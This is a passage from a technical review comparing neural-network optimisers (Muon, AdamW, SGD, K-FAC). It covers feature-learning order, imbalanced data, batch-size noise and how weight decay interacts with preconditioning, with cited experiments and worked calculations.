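Muon's trace was lower than AdamW's on all four datasets, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8. Its validation loss was equal or lower, by at most 0.012, so the two optimisers were compared at nearly equal loss, though on validation data. Scores on the customers' own tasks were level. Muon scored higher on every dataset, by 0.09 on average, on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Since the fine-tuning data did not target IFEval, the gain is in retained general ability rather than performance on the training task.

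O'Neill and colleagues did not control for weight decay. They report no decay coefficients and no runs without decay, and their formula for AdamW includes a decay term while their formula for Muon does not. But decay probably doesn't explain their result. With the 5,000 examples per dataset used elsewhere in the study, one pass takes about 313 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00003, close to the best value for full fine-tuning with AdamW, a decay coefficient of 0.1 would shrink the weights by less than 0.1% over the whole run. Rescaling is also less of a concern than usual, because both optimisers started from the same weights and trained only briefly.

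A more serious alternative explanation is that Muon moved the model less far from its starting weights. Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's. If the software's default mode was used, which scales Muon's updates to the typical size of Adam's, Muon's steps would have been about a third as long. Fine-tuning weakened instruction-following in this study, from an IFEval score of 0.78 before training, so a model that stays closer to its starting weights may forget less. Comparing checkpoints at equal distances from those weights would test this.

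It is also unclear whether flatness caused the better IFEval scores. Across the eight selected checkpoints, lower traces went with higher scores (rank correlation $-0.71$). But the checkpoints form four pairs, and Muon has both the lower trace and the higher score in each, so the correlation could reflect any other difference between the optimisers. In a separate experiment that varied the number of passes, the correlation at fixed loss was only $-0.19$. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size within one training recipe, flatness did not reliably predict task quality at equal loss.

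With one checkpoint per optimiser on each dataset, if the two optimisers were equally good, one of them would still win on all four datasets by chance one time in eight. Other results conflict with a general advantage for Muon in fine-tuning. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) report in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that switching to Muon for full fine-tuning degrades models pretrained with Adam. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, models pretrained with Muon fall behind as the pretraining data grow, even though their pretraining loss stays lower.

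## The order in which different optimisers learn features

An optimiser can also affect performance on new data by changing the order in which a network learns features. Gradient descent tends to fit a simple function first and add complexity gradually, which is known as simplicity bias. Muon, at least with large batches, learns the simple and complex parts together. Whether this helps depends on which patterns in the training data carry over to new data, and there is evidence that it helps in some cases and not in others.

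### Two components in a linear network

Even a two-layer linear network shows the effect. It predicts $\hat y = VUx$, where $U$ and $V$ are weight matrices. The product $VU$ is a linear map, so the second layer doesn't expand what the network can represent, but it changes how the network trains.

When the inputs are whitened, the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs, $\mathbb{E}[yx^\top]$, describes the whole task. Its singular value decomposition splits the task into components, each linking one input direction to one output direction. A component's singular value, $\lambda$, is its strength. Training has to raise the network's value for that component, $\theta$, from near zero to $\lambda$.

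If both layers start aligned with these directions and equal in size, each component evolves on its own and contributes a factor of $\sqrt\theta$ to each layer. The gradient for that factor has size $\sqrt\theta\,(\lambda-\theta)$. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, uses the gradient as it is. Spectral descent, which is Muon with exact orthogonalisation and no momentum, keeps only its sign. Up to a constant factor in time, this gives

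$$\text{gradient flow:}\quad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta(\lambda-\theta), \qquad\qquad \text{spectral descent:}\quad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sqrt\theta\;\mathrm{sign}(\lambda-\theta).$$

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, solve both equations. For two components with strengths 4 and 1 that both start at 0.001, the solutions give these times:

| | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
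| Gradient flow, time to half strength | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Spectral descent, time to full strength | 3.9 | 1.9 |

Under gradient flow, a component grows exponentially at rate $\lambda$ while it is small, so the strong component is learned first. When it is 99% learned, the weak one has reached only 2% of its full strength. Under spectral descent, $\sqrt\theta$ rises at the same constant speed for both, so the weak component is learned first because its final value is smaller.

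Only the order within each row is meaningful. Rescaling the loss would change the times for gradient flow but not for spectral descent, so the table does not show which method is faster.

Between learning one component and the next, gradient flow passes close to saddle points, where the gradient nearly vanishes although the loss is still high. Spectral descent avoids these plateaus. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, attribute Muon's speed to this, and argue that it also removes the simplicity bias.

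In this example both methods end at the same weights because the data determine every weight component. The order of learning can affect performance on new data only if training stops early or the data leave part of the solution undetermined.

### What damping does to the order

*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) extends the calculation to other optimisers, again for aligned linear networks with full gradients and no weight decay. K-FAC without damping gives $d\theta/dt\propto\lambda-\theta$, so all components reach half strength at almost the same time. Damping restores gradient flow's order. In a two-layer network, a component grows as it would under gradient flow while $\theta$ is well below the damping.

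The constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator has a similar effect, because Adam behaves like gradient descent instead of sign descent when its gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$. In the example above, the weak component's first gradient is about 0.03, so the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ would make no difference. Shampoo at first learns components in the same order as gradient flow, but once its running sums have grown enough, components can grow at a rate that no longer depends on their strength.

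Spectral descent learns weak components quickly, but it also quickly removes components that have no support in the data. If $\lambda=0$ and a component starts at 0.001 because of the random initial weights, spectral descent removes it in 0.06 units of time, compared with the 1.9 it needs to learn the weak component. Gradient flow needs 1,000 units to halve the same component. In a finite sample, however, label noise usually gives such a component a small positive strength, which spectral descent learns as readily as it learns any other component.

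### Tasks where gradient descent's order helps

Dragutinović and colleagues built three tasks to find out what Muon loses. In one of them, a small convolutional network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, and every training image has one bright pixel whose position indicates the class. The network can use either the digit or the pixel. To see which it uses, they tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong class.

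SGD's network relied on the digit for longer, while Muon's began to use the pixel earlier. At the end of training, SGD's network followed the digit more often than the pixel when the two conflicted, and Muon's followed the pixel more often. With a faint pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, but with a bright pixel Muon's peak was higher. Gradient descent learns strong components before weak ones, so it learns a bright pixel early and a faint one late.

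The comparison has two weaknesses. Peak accuracy on pixel-free images is a generous measure, because someone who didn't know about the pixel couldn't use that accuracy to choose a checkpoint. Muon also had a weight decay of 0.1, while the description of the set-up gives none for SGD. Weight decay alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, though, because only the pixel's brightness changed along that curve.

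The routing task is better evidence of implicit bias. It has seven input sources and seven outputs, all connected through one shared 64 by 64 linear layer. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and every output should return the same four target vectors. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairs of source and output, and the shared layer is large enough to memorise those 14 pairs separately.

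Both SGD and spectral descent fitted the 14 training pairs perfectly, but only SGD's network also gave the right answers for the 35 unseen pairs. SGD's shared layer had a rank of about 4, the number of directions the task needs, while spectral descent's used many more. This is probably because a route shared by all sources receives gradient from every training pair, so under SGD it grows faster than a route that serves only one pair. Spectral descent's orthogonalisation removes this advantage.

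The training loss was the same and the set-up lists no weight decay, so neither faster fitting nor decay explains the difference. The task is small and artificial, but it isolates the optimiser's effect.

The remaining task uses a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models. It is trained to predict the next number in sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. SGD's transformer did nearly as well on the unseen step of −2 as on the step of 2, while Muon's did poorly on −2. SGD's solution relied mainly on one attention head (a unit that selects which earlier numbers to use), while Muon's relied more evenly on two. This fits the paper's analysis of a simplified attention layer, in which gradient flow learns one head at a time and spectral descent learns all of them together.

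The Muon run had no weight decay, and adding decay of 0.1 or 0.2 did not help. These values were large enough to matter if the code multiplies decay by the learning rate, as Muon's usually does. Over these 40,000 steps, a decay of 0.1 would then shrink a weight that received no other updates to 30% of its original size.

However, SGD also failed on the unseen step when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation or added the usual feed-forward layers. Language models use all three. Like Muon, Adam and AdamW failed in the original set-up, so the result counts against Muon only in comparison with SGD, which hardly anyone uses to train transformers.

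### Tasks where equal rates help

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same mechanism but reaches the opposite conclusion for imbalanced data. It analyses a one-layer linear classifier in which some classes are rarer than others. A rare class forms a weak component, which gradient descent learns late, in this case because the inputs vary less in its direction. Spectral descent learns all classes at the same rate.

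They prove that, under certain conditions on the number of classes and the rarity of the smallest one, spectral descent has a lower loss on the rarest class than gradient descent does, until spectral descent has fully fitted that class. The gap grows at least in proportion to time. The result also holds against gradient descent with a normalised step length, which follows the same path as ordinary gradient descent at a different speed. All three methods end at the same solution.

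These theorems compare the methods at equal times, which is not a fair match. With $k$ classes, an update from spectral descent starts out $\sqrt k$ times as long as one from normalised gradient descent. A matched-loss comparison is easy to work out for the example that Vasudeva and colleagues plot, with three classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. When the average loss on that mixture has fallen to 0.21, the losses on the individual classes are:

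| | 50% class | 30% class | 20% class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Spectral descent | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

So spectral descent's advantage on the rare class is more than faster fitting, but it performs worse on the common class. Overall, it would perform better on a test set with equal numbers from each class and the same on one with the training proportions.

Their experiments on images support this. In one, the network has to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and the background colour matches the label in 99% of the training images, so colour is the strong component and the shape of the digit a weak one. With full batches and no weight decay, Muon did much better than sign descent with momentum or normalised gradient descent with momentum on images whose background colour was the one usually paired with the other label, especially early in training.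 Muon also did better on the rare classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the common classes had 20 times as many images, with batches of 2,048 and again no weight decay.

Weight decay can't explain those gains, but Vasudeva and colleagues chose the CIFAR settings that gave the highest accuracy on rare classes, and they deliberately used large batches. They also describe running one Newton–Schulz iteration per step. If that means one round rather than the usual five, small singular values stay small, and their version of Muon only partly equalises the singular values of the update. The coloured-digit result doesn't depend on this, because exact spectral descent also did well there.

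Adam's results were much closer to Muon's than SGD's were. Adam eventually matched Muon on a task with a misleading digit above each photo and did better than Muon on a language-inference dataset. On a face dataset, Muon needed more training to match Adam. Shampoo and Adam performed almost indistinguishably on the coloured digits. Reweighting the loss towards rare classes, without Muon, had an effect similar to Muon's but stronger. Unlike Muon, reweighting requires knowing which examples belong to the rare group.

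In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared in the training data far more often than others. Muon, Adam and SGD all did well on the people who appeared often. On those who appeared rarely, Muon did much better than Adam, and SGD did poorly.

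Wang and colleagues explain this by treating some of the weight matrices as memories that store each fact as a link between one input direction and one output direction. A fact's frequency then affects the size of its part of the gradient, and Muon evens out those sizes. For a simplified one-layer memory with orthogonal facts, they prove that when Muon has learned any one fact almost perfectly, it has learned all the others almost as well. Gradient descent can leave some facts almost unlearned at that point. Adam can do either, depending on how the facts' directions line up with the individual weights.

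They also switched only parts of a transformer from Adam to Muon and measured the validation loss on web text after 10,000 steps:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None (all Adam) | 3.924 |
| Attention queries and keys | 3.893 |
| Attention values and outputs, feed-forward layers | 3.586 |
| All of the above | 3.565 |

The value, output and feed-forward matrices, which earlier work had identified as the stores of facts, account for about 94% of the gain.

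This is good evidence about where Muon helps, but weaker evidence that it regularises. The biography task measures how well the model has stored its training data, because nobody can infer one invented person's birthday from another's. Wang and colleagues also compare the two optimisers after the same number of steps, when Muon has the lower loss overall. For the one-layer model, however, they plot the gap between the best- and worst-learned facts against the loss. At equal loss, Muon has a smaller gap than gradient descent, and the gap shrinks for every method once it has learned all the facts well.

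### How small batches change Muon's order

All the calculations so far use exact gradients. Jacobs and Burkholz show that noise from small batches can make Muon learn features partly in the order gradient descent does. Suppose the gradient is 4 for one component and 1 for another, and each batch adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The noisy gradient is positive about 66% of the time for the first component and 54% for the second, so the average signs are 0.31 and 0.08. Their ratio is close to the gradients' 4:1, although each update discards the size of the gradient. With a standard deviation of 0.1, both signs would be positive every time and the ratio would be 1:1.

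They assume that the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2\mathcal L$, where $\mathcal L$ is the loss, so that it fades as the model fits the data. The expected change in a component is then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sqrt\theta\;\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\lambda-\theta}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2\mathcal L}}\right)\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2\mathcal L}}\;\sqrt\theta\,(\lambda-\theta).$$

The error function, erf, rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly a straight line around zero. When the noise is large, the input to erf is close to zero, so the expected update is nearly proportional to the gradient. SGD needs no erf correction because zero-mean noise doesn't change its average update.

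The effect is modest in a two-layer network. Suppose the components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001. In the approximate equation, with time rescaled to absorb the first factor, the strong component reaches half strength at time 0.87 and the weak one at 1.70. When the strong component is 99% learned, the weak one is already at 83%, compared with 2% under gradient flow. More layers increase the separation, and with very many layers the equation approaches the one for gradient flow in two layers.

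In Jacobs and Burkholz's simulation of matrix factorisation, small batches restored the order much more clearly than the formula predicts. They suggest that the reason may be real batch noise, which affects only a few directions at a time. However, the batch size was one, and the main run had no momentum. Under those conditions Muon is just SGD with a fixed step length, as it was for a linear classifier with one example per batch, so it would be expected to learn in SGD's order. The order also persisted when they added momentum, which is the more informative result.

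Noise can also change the final solution. In one experiment, a 20-layer network in which each layer only rescales its inputs was trained to recover 100 coefficients, only five of them nonzero, from 40 examples. Full-batch sign descent, which is the same as spectral descent for a diagonal network, reached a low training loss with many nonzero coefficients. With single-example batches or artificial noise, it recovered the five correct ones. In theory, noisy sign descent with $L$ layers should favour a small value of $\sum_i|\theta_i|^{1+1/L}$. With 20 layers the exponent is 1.05, which strongly favours sparse solutions. With two layers it is 1.5, and noise brought the solution closer to the true one but did not recover it exactly.

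For larger networks, Jacobs and Burkholz measure simplicity by effective rank. They divide the singular values of a weight matrix by their sum and take the exponential of the entropy. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 4 and 1 give 1.65. (Wang and colleagues square the singular values first, which would give 1.25, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.)

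In an image transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet, smaller batches gave lower effective ranks at every learning rate tested. For the product of the query and key matrices, the effective rank rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. Larger batches also tended to lower validation accuracy. A language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens, showed a much smaller change in the effective rank summed over its layers:

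| Batch size | Effective rank, fixed learning rate | Accuracy | Effective rank, scaled learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 40.79% | 42,928 | 40.79% |
| 512 | 43,040 | 40.48% | 42,952 | 40.71% |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 40.18% | 43,048 | 40.78% |

Quadrupling the batch size raised the total by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% when the learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size. Accuracy did not change in the second case, so the slightly simpler model was no better at predicting text.

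The rise may also come mostly from taking fewer steps rather than from noise. With a fixed number of tokens, a run with batches of 1,024 takes a quarter as many steps, which can leave the weights closer to their random starting values, and random matrices have a high effective rank. Scaling up the learning rate would partly offset this effect, and the table suggests that it did. Running the same sweep with SGD or AdamW would show whether the trend is specific to Muon.

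Spectral descent failed the routing task with only 14 examples per batch, which is a counterexample to any simple rule about batch size. Each batch contained one example from every training pair, so the noise may have been small compared with the gradient. The formula depends on the ratio of noise to gradient, and batch size is only a rough guide to that ratio.

### Which data and batch sizes should favour which optimiser

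The two sides agree on how Muon changes the order of learning, but they disagree about its value because they chose different data. Muon has the advantage on the coloured digits, where the misleading cue is strong and the useful one is weak. SGD has the advantage when the misleading cue is a faint pixel and the useful one is strong. The question of alignment is the same as in linear regression, except that here it concerns what a network learns early instead of which perfect fit it reaches.

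Muon should therefore do better than SGD when performance depends on rare classes, rare facts or any other weak component, and when the strongest pattern in the training data is misleading. SGD should do better when the weak components are mostly noise or shortcuts, or when a task has a shared rule that the network could also memorise case by case. Early stopping should widen these differences. Training until the model has learned every component should remove them, unless several solutions fit the data perfectly, as in the routing task.

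Muon's behaviour should be most distinct with large batches. If independent sampling of examples is the only source of noise, a batch 100 times larger has a tenth of the noise, so the expected update depends less on the size of the gradient. With small batches, Muon should learn features in an order closer to SGD's and lose some of its advantage on rare items. Nobody in these studies tested this last prediction, which would require several batch sizes on imbalanced data. Batch size is also a confound, as the next section explains.

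The predictions are much less certain for a switch from AdamW to Muon, which is the choice most people face. Adam also doesn't learn features in gradient descent's strict order. It failed the same transformer task as Muon and often matched Muon on imbalanced data. The main exception is rare facts in language models, where Muon had a clear lead over Adam. One could test whether that lead is more than faster fitting by training one model with each optimiser to the same overall loss and comparing their losses on common and rare items. These should match if Muon only fits faster. If Muon learns more evenly, its loss should be lower on the rare items and higher on the common ones.

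## Comparing optimisers with and without weight decay

The preconditioner $P$ may itself bias training towards small norms, flatter minima or a different order of learning. The basic way to separate this effect from that of weight decay is to run each optimiser with and without decay and see how the performance gap between the optimisers changes.

### The basic experiment

The experimenter trains a network with each of two optimisers, say SGD and K-FAC, in three ways: with no decay, with an L2 penalty and with decoupled decay. Each combination is one arm. The network, the data and the number of passes over the data are the same in every arm. The experimenter tunes everything else separately for each arm, including the learning rate and its schedule, the momentum, the damping (or Adam's $\epsilon$) and the decay coefficient. The experimenter then runs each tuned arm with several random seeds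 and scores it on data not used for tuning.

The experiment needs both kinds of decay because each holds something different constant. An L2 penalty gives both optimisers the same objective. Decoupled decay with the same $\eta\lambda$ gives them the same shrinkage per step, but each then pays the penalty that its own $P$ defines. Ye (2024), in *Preconditioning for Accelerated Gradient Descent Optimization and Regularization*, favours that penalty, because it is an ordinary L2 penalty in coordinates where $P$ should have evened out the scale of the weights. For a test of $P$ it is a drawback. (In linear regression, an L2 penalty removed the effect of $P$ at convergence and decoupled decay preserved it.)

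The same runs provide two checks. Under SGD without momentum, the two kinds of decay are equivalent, so those two arms should agree to within the noise. Setting $\lambda=0$ in either kind gives the no-decay arm, so a tuned arm with decay should never have a clearly worse validation score than the arm without it. If it does, the search missed a good setting.

Let $\ell_0$ be K-FAC's lead over SGD in test accuracy without decay, and $\ell_1$ its lead with decay. The main effect of the optimiser is the average of the two. The interaction is $\ell_1-\ell_0$, which also equals K-FAC's gain from decay minus SGD's. The main effect is a fair summary when the interaction is close to zero, but when the interaction is large, the average may not describe any run anyone would want to do.

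With all three kinds of run, the pattern of leads suggests where an advantage comes from. The numbers here are invented:

| Lead with no decay | Lead with L2 penalty | Lead with decoupled decay | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | $P$ has an effect that decay leaves alone |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | The gain comes from the penalty that $P$ defines |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | Decay of either kind changes how the optimiser works |
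| 2 | 0 | 0 | Decay gives SGD whatever $P$ gave K-FAC |

Even the top row does not prove that $P$ regularises, because K-FAC might have reached a lower training loss in all three arms. The optimisers still have to be compared at the same training loss.

Interactions are also harder to measure than leads. If the score varies between seeds with standard deviation $s$ and each arm has $n$ seeds, the standard error is $s\sqrt{2/n}$ for a lead and $2s/\sqrt n$ for an interaction. With $s=0.2$ points and five seeds per arm, the standard errors are 0.13 and 0.18 points. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single lead takes twice as many seeds per arm. Giving every arm the same initial weights and data order, as Frans and colleagues did, can recover some precision if the arms' scores are positively correlated across seeds.

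### K-FAC and SGD on CIFAR

The best-known experiment of this kind is the 2018 study of weight decay by Zhang and colleagues, who trained two convolutional image classifiers, VGG16 and a widened ResNet32, with SGD, Adam and two versions of K-FAC. K-FAC-F uses the Fisher matrix, and K-FAC-G uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, which measures how far a step moves the network's raw outputs rather than its predicted probabilities. Some of the networks had batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to zero mean and unit variance over the batch.

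These are the test accuracies for SGD and K-FAC-G without decay and with decoupled decay. "BN" stands for batch normalisation and "aug" for data augmentation:

| Network and data | SGD | SGD, decay | K-FAC-G | K-FAC-G, decay | K-FAC-G's lead, without → with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 83.20 | 84.87 | 83.85 | 89.81 | 0.65 → 4.94 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, BN | 86.99 | 88.85 | 88.17 | 89.77 | 1.18 → 0.92 |
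| VGG16, CIFAR-10, BN + aug | 91.71 | 93.39 | 93.19 | 93.80 | 1.48 → 0.41 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 85.47 | 86.63 | 85.24 | 90.64 | −0.23 → 4.01 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10, BN | 86.13 | 90.65 | 89.94 | 90.91 | 3.81 → 0.26 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10, BN + aug | 92.95 | 95.14 | 93.44 | 95.04 | 0.49 → −0.10 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100, BN + aug | 68.42 | 73.31 | 67.46 | 73.57 | −0.96 → 0.26 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100, BN + aug | 73.61 | 77.73 | 73.70 | 78.02 | 0.09 → 0.29 |

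For VGG16 without batch normalisation or augmentation, weight decay adds 1.67 points under SGD and 5.96 under K-FAC-G, so the interaction (the difference between the two gains) is +4.29. With batch normalisation and augmentation, the gains are 1.68 and 0.61, and the interaction is −1.07. On the same data, decay therefore creates nearly all of K-FAC-G's advantage over SGD in the plain network but removes most of it in the more realistic one.

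The main effects don't show how much an optimiser's lead can depend on weight decay. On the plain VGG16, K-FAC-G leads by 2.8 points on average, but its lead is far from that figure both with and without decay.

In each setup, the interaction between optimiser and weight decay has the same sign whether measured in accuracy points or as the share of errors removed. The signs could have differed, because a point of accuracy is harder to gain at 93% than at 84%. On the plain VGG16, weight decay removes 10% of SGD's errors and 37% of K-FAC-G's. With batch normalisation and augmentation, it removes 20% of SGD's errors and 9% of K-FAC-G's.

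K-FAC-F shows the pattern even more consistently. Its lead over SGD grew with decay in both plain networks and shrank in all six networks with batch normalisation. With decay, Adam lost 0.7 points relative to SGD on the plain VGG16 but gained almost two on the plain ResNet32, so we can't assume that every preconditioner benefits from decay as K-FAC does.

Zhang and colleagues report no seeds or error bars. With 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, the interaction would have a standard error of about 0.7 points in the first row of the table and 0.5 in the third, if the four networks made independent errors. These figures exclude variation between training runs. The +4.29 is about six standard errors from zero. The −1.07 is only about two, and it is convincing mainly because the results for most of the other networks with batch normalisation agree with it.

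The training budgets also differed. SGD and Adam ran for 200 passes through the data and K-FAC for only 100, with different learning-rate schedules. These differences could account for a lead of half a point in either direction. They are less likely to explain the interaction between optimiser and weight decay, because each optimiser had the same budget with and without decay. Any effect of the budget therefore cancels unless decay itself works better in short or long runs. All the models in the plotted CIFAR runs also reached 100% training accuracy by the end, which limits what faster fitting could explain, though their training losses could still differ.

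The experiment included L2 penalties, but the published results for them are plots without numbers. Decoupled decay did better than L2, as one would expect if the penalty that $P$ defines caused the gain, but under-tuned L2 runs would produce the same result.

### Why decay does more for K-FAC in plain networks

Under K-FAC-G, decoupled weight decay approximately penalises how sharply the network's outputs respond to its inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks, and a short calculation shows why it holds.

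Let the network be $f(x)=W_k\cdots W_1x$, with no biases. Let $w_l$ be the weights of layer $l$ and $J_l$ the derivative of the outputs with respect to $w_l$. K-FAC-G's preconditioner is the inverse of a curvature matrix with one block per layer, $C_l=\mathbb{E}[J_l^\top J_l]$. The output is linear in each layer's weights, so $J_lw_l=f(x)$.

Decoupled decay moves the layer by $-\eta\lambda w_l$. Without damping, this is the step K-FAC would take if the loss contributed an extra gradient of $\lambda C_lw_l$, and

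$$\lambda C_l w_l=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[J_l^\top J_lw_l]=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[J_l^\top f(x)]=\nabla_{w_l}\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2 .$$

This holds for every layer at once, so decay acts as a penalty on the size of the outputs. Now write $f(x)=Jx$, where $J$ is the input–output Jacobian, the derivative of the outputs with respect to the inputs. If the inputs are whitened, then

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|Jx\|^2=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(J^\top J\;\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\big)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|J\|_F^2 .$$

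SGD's decay penalises the weights instead. In the model $f(x)=abx$ from the discussion of sharpness, its penalty is proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,\,0.1)$, so SGD can lower the penalty by rebalancing the layers without changing any prediction. K-FAC's penalty is proportional to $(ab)^2$, which is 1 at both points, so K-FAC can lower it only by changing the function.

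Real classifiers are nonlinear, and although the identity $J_lw_l=f(x)$ still holds in ReLU networks without biases, K-FAC's Kronecker approximation is no longer exact. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the Jacobian in trained networks. In ResNet32, weight decay lowered the Jacobian's squared norm from 2,115 to 64 under K-FAC-G, a factor of 33, but only from 2,765 to 1,074 under SGD. In VGG16, it lowered the squared norm from 498 to 51 under K-FAC-G and from 564 to 142 under SGD.

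Without decay, K-FAC-G's squared norms were only 12% and 24% below SGD's. So by this measure $P$ alone made little difference, as with accuracy in the plain networks. The large effect required both $P$ and decay.

It is less certain that the smaller Jacobian caused the better accuracy. Across networks of various sizes, all trained to 100% training accuracy, a smaller Jacobian norm correlated with a smaller generalisation gap, but other properties of the networks could explain this. A more direct test would be to add an explicit Jacobian penalty to SGD, tune it until the norm matches K-FAC's, and check whether SGD also reaches about 90% accuracy. Increasing SGD's ordinary weight decay is unlikely to achieve this, since that coefficient had already been tuned on validation data.

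### How decay changes K-FAC's damping

Batch normalisation removes most of this effect, because shrinking the weights of a normalised layer changes neither the function nor its Jacobian. The penalty still has this effect only through the final layer, which has no normalisation after it.

SGD and Adam still gain from decay in these networks. Zhang and colleagues applied decay to some layers and not others, and found that almost all the gain came from the layers with batch normalisation. Decay shrinks the weights in those layers, which raises the effective learning rate. When the researchers reproduced this effect without decay by rescaling the weights, they recovered nearly all the gain (the next section describes that experiment).

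K-FAC should get no such benefit. Let $\rho$ be the norm of a layer's weights $w$, and $\hat w=w/\rho$ their direction. With batch normalisation, the gradient at $w$ is $1/\rho$ times the gradient at $\hat w$, and the curvature matrix $C$ is $1/\rho^2$ times as large. With damping $\delta$, the step relative to the size of the weights is proportional to

$$\frac1\rho\Big(\frac{C(\hat w)}{\rho^2}+\delta I\Big)^{-1}\frac{\nabla L(\hat w)}{\rho}=\big(C(\hat w)+\rho^2\delta\, I\big)^{-1}\nabla L(\hat w).$$

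If $\delta=0$, K-FAC rotates the weights at a rate that doesn't depend on their norm $\rho$. This helps explain why the interaction between optimiser and weight decay changes sign. In plain networks, decay penalises the function more strongly under K-FAC than under SGD. With batch normalisation, decay raises SGD's effective learning rate, an increase that K-FAC doesn't need.

But practical K-FAC uses damping, and its effective value in the formula is $\rho^2\delta$. These experiments use $\delta=0.001$. For two directions with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, K-FAC without damping would scale the gradient 100 times as much in the flat direction as in the sharp one. With damping, this ratio is 91 when $\rho^2=10$, 10 when $\rho^2=1{,}000$, and 1.1 when $\rho^2=100{,}000$, which makes K-FAC almost the same as gradient descent. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which limits the effective damping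 and so keeps K-FAC a second-order method.

The problem is worse for the Fisher matrix, which shrinks during training. For a classifier, it contains the factor $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and this factor approaches zero as the predictions become certain. With two classes, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.001 at $p=0.999$. In the first layer of a ResNet32, at normalised weights, the Fisher matrix shrank by four orders of magnitude in the first 50 passes, while the Gauss–Newton matrix doubled in size. Consistent with this, decay on the layers with batch normalisation helped K-FAC-F more than K-FAC-G, although decay on the final layer mattered most for both.

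So turning decay off also changes $P$. Since damping affects which solution a preconditioned optimiser reaches, K-FAC without decay may have a different implicit bias from K-FAC with decay. Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the decay but normally left the damping $\delta$ at 0.001. Their runs without decay may therefore have had too much damping by the end of training, which would exaggerate the benefit of decay for K-FAC. A cleaner comparison would divide $\delta$ by the squared norm of each layer's weights as they grow in the runs without decay. If damping explains the gain from decaying the normalised layers, this change should produce the same gain.

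Adam's $\epsilon$ raises the same concern. In a layer with batch normalisation, weights that are 100 times larger have gradients 100 times smaller, so $\epsilon$ is 100 times larger relative to the gradients.

### An L2 penalty that did nothing for Adam

Using an L2 penalty for every optimiser and calling it weight decay is an easy mistake to make in this experiment. Loshchilov and Hutter trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each combination of learning rate and decay coefficient in a grid. When both optimisers had an L2 penalty, SGD's best settings clearly beat Adam's, and Adam's best results were about the same as with $\lambda=0$. With decoupled weight decay, Adam's results rivalled those of SGD.

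SGD's apparent advantage therefore depended on the form of weight decay. Anyone who had run only the L2 experiments would have compared regularised SGD with effectively unregularised Adam, and might have blamed the preconditioner for the difference. Loshchilov and Hutter suggest that this partly explains Adam's reputation for generalising badly, since common software then offered only the L2 version.

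Decoupling weight decay lowered Adam's test error by more than faster fitting can explain. In runs of 1,800 passes, Adam with decoupled decay often reached a lower training loss than Adam with an L2 penalty, but it also had lower test error when their training losses were similar. All of these runs used a learning rate of 0.001, and they covered twelve values of the L2 coefficient and seven of the decay coefficient, so neither version's results depended on a single coefficient value.

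The grids also show how a learning-rate sweep at fixed $\lambda$ can mislead. For SGD with an L2 penalty, the good settings lay along a diagonal, where a higher learning rate needed a smaller $\lambda$. Changing either one alone made the results worse because the penalty shrinks the weights by $\eta\lambda$ per step. A sweep over $\eta$ therefore also varies the amount of shrinkage.

Loshchilov and Hutter's decoupled decay does not multiply the weight decay $\lambda$ by the learning rate $\eta$, and with it the best values of the two became nearly independent. Most AdamW code does multiply by $\eta$, which makes the best $\lambda$ depend on $\eta$ again. Searching over $\eta$ and the product $\eta\lambda$ avoids this dependence.

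The best amount of weight decay also depends on the length of the run. Loshchilov and Hutter found that longer runs needed less decay per step, and proposed making it proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps. By that rule, doubling the number of steps lowers the best value by about 29%. A coefficient tuned in short trial runs will then be too strong for longer final runs, and the error may differ between optimisers.

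### How much tuning is enough

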